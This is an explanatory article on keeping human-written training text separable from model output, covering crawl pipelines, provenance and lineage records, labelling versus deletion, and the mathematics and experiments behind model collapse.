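# Keeping Human Training Data Separable from Model Output

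## What does it mean to keep human data separable from model output?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train it by running an enormous collection of existing text, the training corpus, through the program and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until the predictions improve. Until about 2022, people had written most of the text in these corpora. Now the websites where developers collect text also contain chatbot output, and developers generate some training text on purpose, so a new model is trained partly on the output of older ones.

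Some researchers expect repeated rounds of training on model output to degrade models, an effect they call model collapse. Whether or not they are right, it matters whether anyone could still find the human writing and go back to it if damage did appear. A corpus is separable when somebody can pick out the human part with a known error rate. The definition includes the error rate because no method sorts web text perfectly, and a user who does not know how often the sorting fails cannot tell how much machine text remains in the part labeled human.

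### From web page to corpus

Most of the text is first collected by crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. The best-known public collection belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes a new archive about once a month. The November 2026 archive has 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. According to Common Crawl, filtered crawl data supplied most of the training tokens (words and fragments of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

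The archive keeps each page roughly as the web server sent it. Developers then extract the readable text and throw away menus, advertisements and code. Common Crawl also offers text it has already extracted, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, found that version full of leftover menu text. The model's developers were able to go back to the raw captures only because these had been kept.

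Extraction can also lose information about the page. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four widely used ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and finds that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date. The crawl date may survive, but a page crawled in 2025 may have been published in 2009. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, points out that anyone can change a date stamp, but dates are still one of the few easily obtained clues to whether a text predates chatbots.

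The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last of them from the end of 2024. Rules of thumb about quality and a test for English cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, which is reasonable if the aim is fresh text. But the earliest copy is more useful for separating human from machine writing, because a capture from 2015 is good evidence that no chatbot wrote the page, whereas one from 2024 is no evidence of that.

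The last step is mixing, where developers decide how much of each kind of text to train the model on. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence scored 7.75 billion web documents for quality, labelled them by topic and format, and then chose subsets. A high quality score doesn't show that a person wrote the document, because a fluent machine-written article can score as well as a fluent human one. The team trained four of its models on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic.

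### How model output gets back in

Synthetic data is material that a model generated. K2-Horizon's developers included it deliberately, and much of it is material that people seldom write down, such as step-by-step reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. Developers often generate synthetic data with other groups' models as well as their own. The Korean company SK Telecom used both, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

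Model output also gets into training data by accident. Someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, a crawler saves the page, the filters pass it because it reads well, and a later model trains on it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained its base model only on web pages and e-books, with no added synthetic data, but that some of the pages held "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". More recent crawls are more likely to contain model output. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus with web pages up to October 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT.

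Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helped publish an experiment that placed an earlier Claude model in a fictional setting with an invented chicken company called Jones Foods. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, about 150,000 transcripts from the experiment ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data. The text was intact, but the instructions that explained the fiction were missing, so the data no longer included a record of what the text was. An early version of the new model began to refer to Jones Foods as though the company had really been involved in its training.

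Some of the terms in this area are misleading. Burden and colleagues call unwanted machine text "contamination", but they note that AI developers usually use the word for test questions that have leaked into training data. The word "natural" is even more misleading. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on a model from the Russian company Yandex, divides a corpus into natural data (web pages, books, code, news), semi-synthetic data (augmented web pages, or generated solutions to existing problems) and fully synthetic data, where a model generated both the task and the answer. The middle category is useful because a great deal of text is neither purely human nor purely machine. But "natural" here means only that the developer did not generate the text. DeepSeek likewise calls its crawled pages "naturally occurring", even though some contain answers generated by OpenAI's models.

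When the loop runs several times, so that each model trains on data that includes the output of earlier models, the result is recursive training. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the distribution of text that the current model produces, and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.2, a fifth of the text comes from the model. In the formula, the developer sets $\lambda_t$. In a web crawl, it depends on what the web contained and what the filters passed, and the human data is already mixed with model output. Developers could choose $\lambda_t$ again if they could separate the two.

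### Provenance and lineage

Two kinds of record help keep human data separable from model output. One is provenance, which records where a single item came from and when, who or what made it, and what anyone did to it afterwards. For example, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) used a model to rewrite scientific papers into 934 training documents, and attached to each document a row of data that links it to its source paper.

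Lineage is the chain that links a model to its datasets, and those datasets to the models that generated parts of them. Database researchers distinguish "where" lineage, which covers the inputs an output depends on, from "how" lineage, which covers what was done to those inputs to produce the output. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) applies this distinction to synthetic data.

In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced these chains by hand for 15 families of models and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some as many as nine steps away from the finished model. They found that Olmo 3 was trained on text generated by its predecessor, OLMo 2. It also depended indirectly on Meta's Llama models, though its developers had avoided using them directly because of the licence. The fine-tuning data took prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3, which had taken some from another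 called Big-Math, which Llama 3.1 had rewritten. A developer who checks only the immediate supplier will miss indirect dependencies like this.

This arrangement is not rare, at least among the smaller datasets that developers use to refine a model after its main training. *OpenDataArena* (2025) concludes that most new open datasets of this kind rework existing ones and that little is created from scratch. Tracing them depends on what each publisher documented. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) distinguishes datasets that copy an older one unchanged from those that use it as seed material for a model. This difference can affect whether human text is passed along unchanged, but some publishers say only that their data is "based on" something else.

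### Excluding, labelling and recovering

There are at least three ways to protect human data, though people who want to protect it tend to talk as if there were only one. They can exclude machine text, label it, or make sure they can recover the human part later.

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents, 80 written by people and 20 by a model, and nobody recorded which are which. The owner may know from a survey that a fifth of such text is machine-written, but that does little to identify the machine-written documents in this corpus. Removing 20 documents at random would, on average, discard 16 human ones and 4 machine ones, leaving the share of machine text at a fifth.

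The owner now buys a detector, a classifier that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 machine documents and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 human ones (the figures are invented, but both kinds of mistake are normal). Exclusion means deleting all 24, which leaves a much cleaner corpus of 72 human and 4 machine documents. But the deletion is permanent. A better detector may later catch the remaining 4 machine documents, but the owner can't recover the 8 human ones, or any deleted machine text that turns out to be useful.

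Labelling uses the same detector, with the same mistakes, and records each result in a column beside the document. Today's training set can be the same 76 documents, but the other 24 stay on the disk. Next year's detector can then score all 100 again, or the owner can train one model with the flagged documents and one without and compare them. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) calls this "non-destructive filtering". It annotated about 1.4 billion pairs of English texts and applied the filters only at training time, which left 665 million pairs in use and let others set different thresholds.

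Keeping that option has some value because developers do change their minds. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixes of data and projected that the one that did best in small trial models would do worst at the larger size they planned to build. The comparison concerned sources such as web text and mathematics, not human versus machine writing, but a team that had deleted the rejected data after the small trials could not have switched to another mix.

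Accurate labels don't guarantee that the human text can be recovered. Suppose that 10 of the 20 machine documents began as human ones, which the owner tidied up with a model and saved over the originals. The labels correctly mark them as rewritten, but the owner can recover only 80 of the 90 human documents the collection once held. Recovery requires the original text or a working pointer to it. It doesn't always require labels, because an owner who made a dated copy of the human documents before adding anything else can go back to that copy.

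Climate science has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Researchers feed thermometer and balloon readings into models that produce complete maps of the past atmosphere, and other researchers use those maps much as they would use measurements. The field has therefore had to keep the readings separate from the model output while under hostile scrutiny.

Labels can also help developers exclude text. After the Jones Foods affair, Anthropic began adding "canary strings", distinctive character sequences that software can search for, to the transcripts it publishes. Any developer who looks for the string can leave those pages out of a corpus, or keep them and know what they are.

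### Detectable and reversible

"Detectable" and "reversible" mean different things for a corpus and for a model that has already trained on it. Machine text in a corpus is detectable if someone can find it, or at least estimate how much there is, with a stated error rate. In the example above, the detector misses 20 percent of the machine documents and wrongly flags 10 percent of the human ones. The owner can learn these rates only by testing the detector on documents whose origin is certain. The mixing is reversible if the owner can restore the human part to what it was before.

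For a trained model, detection means noticing that the model has lost or picked up something, and then tracing the change to its data. Noticing the change usually requires a fixed point of comparison, such as an earlier model or a set of human texts. Anthropic was lucky when tracing its case, because Jones Foods is a very distinctive name. Ordinary machine-written prose contains nothing so easy to search for.

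Reversal is harder for a model because the weights do not hold documents as separate entries that someone could take out. One remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The K2 Team did this three times in the later training of its largest model, going back at most 1,249 steps, though it did so to get a run going again, not to remove machine text. A rollback does not change the corpus. Earlier in the same project, a sudden jump in the model's error came back at the same step when the run resumed from the same checkpoint. Someone who rolls back a model to get rid of bad data therefore has to find that data before resuming training.

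Another remedy is further training. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on prompts from the old experiment, paired with answers modelled on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the transcripts had not affected. This removed most of the odd behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment to assess the new model.

The remaining option is to train a new model on the human text, if anyone still has it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) write that indiscriminate training on model output causes "irreversible defects in the resulting models". The defects are irreversible within a chain of models each trained on the previous one's output, because the next model cannot learn a fact missing from that output. They need not be irreversible for a developer who kept the original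 corpus, and Shumailov and colleagues call for continued access to the original data.

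## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

In the simplest case, researchers train a first model on human data and use it to generate a new dataset. They train a second model on that dataset alone, train a third only on the second model's output, and so on. Researchers call this regime replacement, because each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. It is harsher than training on web data, since old pages mostly stay up, but it makes the source of the damage easy to see.

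Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The main one is finite sampling. A dataset holds only some of what a model could produce, so each generation learns from an incomplete sample of the previous one's output. The second is limited expressiveness, where the model cannot represent the data however much of it there is. For instance, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts a lot of weight in the gap between them. On its own, this adds error only once, because the next bell curve can represent the first one exactly. The third is imperfect learning, where the training procedure misses the best fit the model could have reached. These errors build up over generations because no model after the first has any human data to correct them.

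Their general formula lets each new dataset combine data from the newest model, the previous generation's dataset and the original human source, in any proportions. The proofs cover only pure replacement, where all the data comes from the newest model. Early copies of the article gave the wrong condition for these proofs, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*.

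### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A bell curve, or Gaussian, has just two parameters, its mean and its variance (how widely the values spread). Suppose that each generation draws $n$ values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, $\bar{x}$:

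$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate comes out slightly low. On average it is low by a factor of exactly $1-1/n$, and the shortfall compounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, the curve loses 1 percent of its expected variance per generation. After 100 generations, about 37 percent ($0.99^{100}$) remains. With $n = 10{,}000$, the same loss takes about 10,000 generations.

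The standard correction for this bias is to divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this correction, the variance itself still goes to zero with probability 1.

The errors multiply across generations, so overestimating the variance by 10 percent and then underestimating it by 10 percent leaves $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$ of the original. Most chains therefore shrink, while a few grow enough to raise the average above the median. With $n = 100$ and the corrected estimate, the median chain keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations. Maximum likelihood adds a downward bias, so the median chain keeps only about 13 percent, although the average is 37 percent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single chain,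 since no developer can afford to train thousands of chains and average them.

The mean also drifts. Each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount, and nothing corrects the error. The steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, so the curve ends up as a narrow spike, usually away from the original mean. This assumes a fixed sample size. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that collapse occurs in Gaussian fitting and linear regression unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the earlier data is kept.

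### How a rare item disappears

Text is more like a long list of separate items (words, phrases, facts) than like a bell curve. Take an item with a probability of 0.001 and a sample of 1,000. On average the sample contains it once, but the chance that it is missing altogether is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, it gives the missing item a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce it. An item that survives one round can still be lost in the next. The chance that the rare item is gone after ten generations is about 84 percent. An item with a probability of 0.1 is in practically no danger over the same period, so the rare material at the edges of the distribution, called the tails, disappears first.

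If the process runs long enough, it ends up repeating a single item forever. The rare item has a 0.1 percent chance of being that item. Its frequency averaged over many chains stays at 0.001, but in any single chain it eventually reaches either 0 or 1.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that the expected number of generations before only one item is left is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. They conclude that, with something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the rarest items disappear much sooner. Even in a sample of a trillion, an item with an expected count of one has a 37 percent chance of being absent. A larger dataset leaves fewer items this rare, but those that remain are just as likely to disappear.

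Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work out the total error for a simple model that predicts the next token from observed frequencies. If $R_0$ is the expected squared error of the first model, then under pure replacement with samples of fixed size $n$

$$R_t = R_0 + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)R_{t-1}$$

Each generation adds new sampling error and keeps nearly all of the earlier error. The total climbs towards $nR_0$, the expected error once the model always produces the same token. If a tenth of each generation's data is fresh human text and $n$ is 1,000, the error levels off at about $5.2R_0$ instead of approaching $1{,}000R_0$.

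Real language models copy frequencies only approximately and give some probability to sentences absent from their training data, so a lost turn of phrase may come back by chance. This helps less with facts. A model may still produce a plausible birth date for an obscure composer, but without the original text it has no information that makes the right one more likely.

### The 2024 experiment with a language model

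Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which was small even at the time. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text with about two million tokens. Then they split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs.

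The measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing at random among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after fine-tuning on the human text. When later generations kept none of the original training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. That is a substantial loss, though the models still did much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When every generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original data, perplexity stayed below about 42. The two conditions aren't strictly comparable, because models in the second also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

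More of the generated text consisted of sequences that were very likely under the first model, but later models also began to produce sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage on revival architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The team suspected that repeated phrases might be causing the decline, so they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

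It is hard to tell how much the experiment shows about the web. Some of its conditions were mild, since every generated passage continued a human-written prompt and the team used human text to pick the best model at each stage. Another was severe, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording. The bell curve and rare item examples lose variety only by chance, but here the generation method also removed some. The dataset was also about ten million times smaller than the 22 trillion tokens used to train K2-Horizon's models.

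### Images, and the cost of choosing the best ones

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, looked more closely at selection. They trained each generation of image models from scratch. One series began with 70,000 photographs of faces, and another with handwritten digits. The team measured quality (whether the images look real) separately from diversity (whether they cover the range of real images).

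When each model trained only on its predecessor's images, with no selection of the better ones, quality and diversity both fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. In practice, people usually pick out the best images or use a setting that trades variety for quality. With that setting on, the digits stayed readable, but diversity fell faster, until there was close to one version of each digit. Language models have a similar setting, called temperature, and Xie and Hu note that low temperatures remove rare material from the text that becomes the next training set.

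In these experiments, keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding new real images to each training set could stop it. Quality then settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data, not on how good the first model had been. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data helped, because it carried information from real data that earlier models were trained on.

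*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes "mitigating" the damage from training on model output, where the error stays bounded, from the stronger result of "preventing" it, where later models are never worse than the first. It reports that no one had yet managed prevention in a closed loop without outside knowledge. Image researchers have since found a use for the degradation. *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (2026) cites a method by Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk that improves a generator by "negative extrapolation", which roughly means moving it in the opposite direction to the one that training on its own output would move it.

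### Many models learning from one another

Models trained on web text are exposed to the output of many other models as well as their own. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers reuse older datasets and add newly collected web text, and that different developers' datasets overlap. They then analysed a setting in which each developer has some private data and some public data in common with the others, and later trains on everyone's published output.

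A model can learn a concept from another developer's private data by training on the output of that developer's model, without ever seeing the data itself. But this training also makes the models more alike. Both effects appeared in a mathematical analysis using linear regression and in experiments with language models.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several models slows collapse. They divided a fixed 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round they pooled the output, shuffled it and shared it out again, for ten rounds. The single model did best at first, as expected, since each of the 16 had only 50,000 tokens to learn from. It then got worse quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best.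 Larger models and more data made the collapse of the single model worse. The advantage of having several models remained when a tenth of each round's data was original text.

Today's market may not offer the same protection. Hodel and West's models differed because they learned from separate pieces of text, whereas the big developers all train on much the same web text. If training on shared output makes models more alike, as Vu and colleagues found, the protection may also weaken over time.

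Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, give an exact condition for model collapse, which they define as error that grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of human data. A source is stable if it never changes, such as a store of human data or a model that nobody updates any more. A model collapses if it belongs to a group of models that gets no data, directly or indirectly, from a stable source, or if it learns from such a group, even through other models.

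In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if human data makes up most of its training set. Conversely, a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if that data traces back only to stable sources. Adding a single training link can also cause collapse. In another example, several models train on the output of a frozen model without collapsing, until the frozen model starts training on the output of one of them. Those two models then form a closed loop, and every model downstream collapses.

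These results concern endless rounds of training and were proved for linear regression and related statistical methods, so they don't predict how soon a commercial language model would get worse. Every major developer probably also has some human data. But the results do suggest that a developer who knows only the human share of its own corpus is missing relevant information about what its suppliers' models were trained on, however many steps away those suppliers are.

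*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses the mathematics of epidemics. In its framework, contaminated corpora infect models during training, and the models infect other corpora when people publish their output. This is a natural way to describe contamination that spreads in both directions, though the paper presents the framework as stylized.

### What counts as collapse?

So far "collapse" has meant shrinking variance, a vanished item, worse perplexity and unbounded error. Schaeffer and colleagues think this loose usage has harmed the debate. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, many of them never stated. They also predicted what will happen when developers train large models on the real web, though not separately for every definition.

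| What counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Average error rises quickly and severely | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all compared with training on human data | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| Extra data improves models at a different rate than before | May happen |
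| Whole groups of content vanish or blur together | Will happen, extent unknown |
| Rare content vanishes | Will happen, extent unknown |
| Models produce content unlike anything in the human data | No separate forecast |

The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not under another. In one of the image experiments that kept the original photographs, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

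Even the bell curve is ambiguous. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, and it is tempting to blame the vanishing variance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the wandering mean is responsible. In fact the result depends on which estimate of the variance one uses. With the corrected estimate, the expected squared drift of the mean grows by $\sigma_0^2/n$ every generation, forever. Under maximum likelihood the steps shrink fast enough that the total never exceeds $\sigma_0^2$:

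$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t = \sigma_0^2$$

So only one version of the example collapses by the "without limit" definition, although both end as a spike with no variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar complaint about the OPT-125m experiment. Using the 2023 preprint, they read the perplexity as rising, falling back and settling 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, a milder degradation than the journal version reports. In their view, this counts as collapse only because the later models produced strange new text, since it does not show error growing without limit or rare content being lost.

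They also object to the set-ups behind most of the alarming results, in which model output replaces the earlier data. In practice, "the entire internet is not deleted" after a developer trains a model. They want researchers to study more realistic conditions, where computing power, datasets and data quality all increase, and synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, even if the human share falls. When new data is added to the old, average error stays bounded in the settings that theorists have analysed.

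This is a good argument against the idea that future models will produce only babble. Xie and Hu still call recovery from collapse "nearly impossible", but that also assumes that nobody kept the human data. Replacement may still occur on a scale much smaller than the whole web, for example when a rewritten fine-tuning dataset takes the place of the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the argument is weaker for rare content. The reassuring results concern average error, and the researchers knew of no work connecting the other definitions of model collapse to how data builds up over time. Average error can barely change even when a model loses rare content. Suppose one in a thousand tokens in a test text is of some rare kind, and a model comes to give those tokens a thousandth of the probability they should have. For practical purposes the model has lost them, yet its overall perplexity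 rises by less than 1 percent, from 34 to about 34.2.

They also reject setting human data aside for the future, arguing that the leading laboratories already have it. That is probably true of text from before 2022. But that text contains nothing about later events, and a laboratory that keeps crawling the web gets newer human writing already mixed with model output.

People whose language or culture was already rare in the data are the most likely to notice the loss. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that collapse particularly threatens low-resource and marginalized communities because the tails of the distribution shrink and training becomes less efficient. They don't measure this effect, but their argument is consistent with how resampling works. A phrase that appears only once in a corpus may disappear in the first round of resampling, while one that appears a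 million times will survive many rounds.

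## How much human data must be kept, and does it have to be labelled?

Accumulation, where developers keep their old corpora and add new material, is more realistic than replacement. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked whether models still collapse when the original data stays in every training set but makes up a shrinking share of it.

They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The first model learns its weights from $T$ real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each later generation takes the same inputs, gets new answers from the latest model and adds fresh noise. If the next model learns only from those new answers, its expected squared error after $n$ generations is

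$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If it learns from all the answers so far, including the original ones, the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

In both formulas the fraction is the first model's error. Ten generations of replacement multiply that error by 10, while ten of accumulation multiply it by $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 1.55, and the multiplier stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much to the error, which is squared.

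| Training data | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, datasets of fixed size | 10 | 100 |
| Replacement, datasets that grow each time | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all of it human | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

Part of the benefit comes from having more data, but keeping the old data is what stops the error from growing without limit. If each generation instead gets a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the error still grows roughly as the logarithm of $n$.

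After ten generations of accumulation, the corpus is ten times its original size, but the model has about 15 times the error it would have if people had supplied all of the data (assuming $T$ is much larger than $d$). Its error is 1.55, compared with 1 for the first model, so the nine synthetic batches did net harm. A developer can undo that harm by training on the original batch alone, but only if they can still identify it.

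Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of kindergarten-level stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replacement raised the error on unseen stories in every configuration, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. The "real" data was itself synthetic, which hardly matters for measuring drift from a fixed starting point, but such simple stories have few rare words to lose. The team's experiment with photographs of faces is a better test of whether rare features survive. Accumulation preserved the main differences between faces, such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, and the error rose slowly.

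### Training on a sample of the pile

Training on all the data takes more computing power as the data accumulates. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested a compromise in which all the data is kept but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. By the hundredth generation, only one in a hundred examples in the pool is original, so a sample of 1,000 contains about ten original examples.

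They tried this in five settings, from bell curves to the pretraining of small language models. The error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This is probably because the sample also includes output from early models, which had not yet drifted far. When bell curves are fitted to 100 values per generation, the expected squared drift of the mean equals the original variance after 100 generations of replacement. Under full accumulation, it always stays below 1.7 percent of that variance.

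Kazdan and colleagues then asked whether the number of original examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on many different mixtures of original and synthetic examples. Both had a clear effect, but the number alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in test error, while the share alone accounted for 34 percent.

With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding about as many synthetic ones lowered the error. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always raised it, and removing them all could sometimes help more than doubling the original data. A developer can remove them only if somebody knows which examples are synthetic. The threshold of 1,024 is specific to this model and dataset, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

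### Can one document in a thousand spoil a corpus?

Bounded error is a weak standard, because developers pay for more data expecting error to keep falling, as it normally does when datasets grow. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that a synthetic share of just 0.1 percent can stop this decline. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gave the figure as 1 percent.

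They too analyse linear regression, but their synthetic data comes from a source that follows a slightly wrong rule. Let $\lambda$ be the synthetic share, $n$ the total number of examples, and $c^2$ a measure of how wrong the rule is. For large datasets the error is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + \lambda^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks $\sigma^2 d/n$ towards zero but doesn't change $\lambda^2c^2$, because the proportion of wrong examples stays the same. The error therefore settles at a floor. This paper uses "collapse" to mean reaching that floor, even if the error doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

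Because the synthetic share is squared, the floor is very low when that share is small. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $c^2 = 1$, a value the paper treats as very low quality, the floor is one millionth. If $\sigma^2$ is also 1, ordinary sampling error stays above that floor until the dataset has a million examples per input. With a synthetic share of 10 percent, the floor is 0.01, and sampling error reaches it at a hundred examples per input. Linear regression gives no way to convert these figures into language model tokens, but the 0.1 percent result describes the limit of very large datasets and is not a safety threshold for web crawls.

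The team also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, with synthetic text making up from 0.1 to 100 percent of the data. Moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as they trained on more tokens. Dohmatob and colleagues expect improvement to plateau eventually, but the experiment does not demonstrate this. In a separate test on purely synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones when trained on less than about 10 billion tokens and worse when trained on more than about 30 billion, so using a bigger model does not reliably help.

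The theorem assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows, that the training procedure treats every example alike, and that the source of the synthetic data stays wrong in the same way however much data the developer collects. A critic could reject these assumptions. The paper also defines synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from the real one. If $c = 0$, the floor disappears, so the theorem has little bearing on a machine-written mathematics solution that someone has checked and found correct.

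Kazdan and colleagues add that real developers filter their data heavily, which none of these models includes. They think collapse is unlikely if new human data keeps arriving. By collapse they mean a model becoming useless, so Dohmatob and colleagues could still be right that extra data has become less valuable. Both points hold in the regression example when data accumulates, because the error stays bounded but nine extra batches bring no improvement.

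### A steady supply of new human writing

In Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis, the source of synthetic data never learns. On the web, newer models replace older ones and may have learned from human writing published in the meantime. Bakshi and Chakraborty cover this case with their next-token model. Each generation trains on $n$ fresh, unmarked examples, a share $\lambda$ of them from the latest model and the rest from people. If $R_0$ is again the first model's error, the long-run error is

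$$R_\infty = \frac{R_0}{1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\lambda^2}$$

This formula gives the $5.2R_0$ mentioned earlier when $n = 1{,}000$ and a tenth of the examples are human. The error settles at about $1.3R_0$ if half of them are human, and at $48R_0$ if one in a hundred is. So a little human data prevents collapse, if collapse means unlimited growth in error or total loss of variety, but a developer is unlikely to accept 48 times the original error.

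If the human share stays above some fixed level and each dataset is larger than the last, the error eventually falls to zero, even without labels. The human share can even shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of generations, provided the datasets grow in proportion to $t^2$. The paper's condition for guaranteeing an improvement at every step requires faster growth. When a tenth of the data is human, it requires each dataset to be more than five times as large as the previous one.

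All this depends on the human data being new. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that accumulating old data alone cannot make later models better than the first. Keeping old data limits the damage, but only new human writing adds information, which matters for anyone who plans to rely on a corpus frozen in 2022.

### What labels add

Even if the error can fall to zero without labels, they are still useful, partly because the error can fall faster with them. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who receives a new batch of mixed data in each round and can't tell which examples are synthetic. The simplest task is to estimate an average, and the ordinary method is to weight all the data equally.

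As long as at most half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, just as it would with purely human data. When the synthetic share $\lambda$ is above half, the error falls in proportion to $1/t^{2(1-\lambda)}$. If 90 percent of the new data is synthetic, this is $1/t^{0.2}$, and halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. If all of it is synthetic, the error levels off at $\pi^2/6$ times its starting value, the same limit as in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression.

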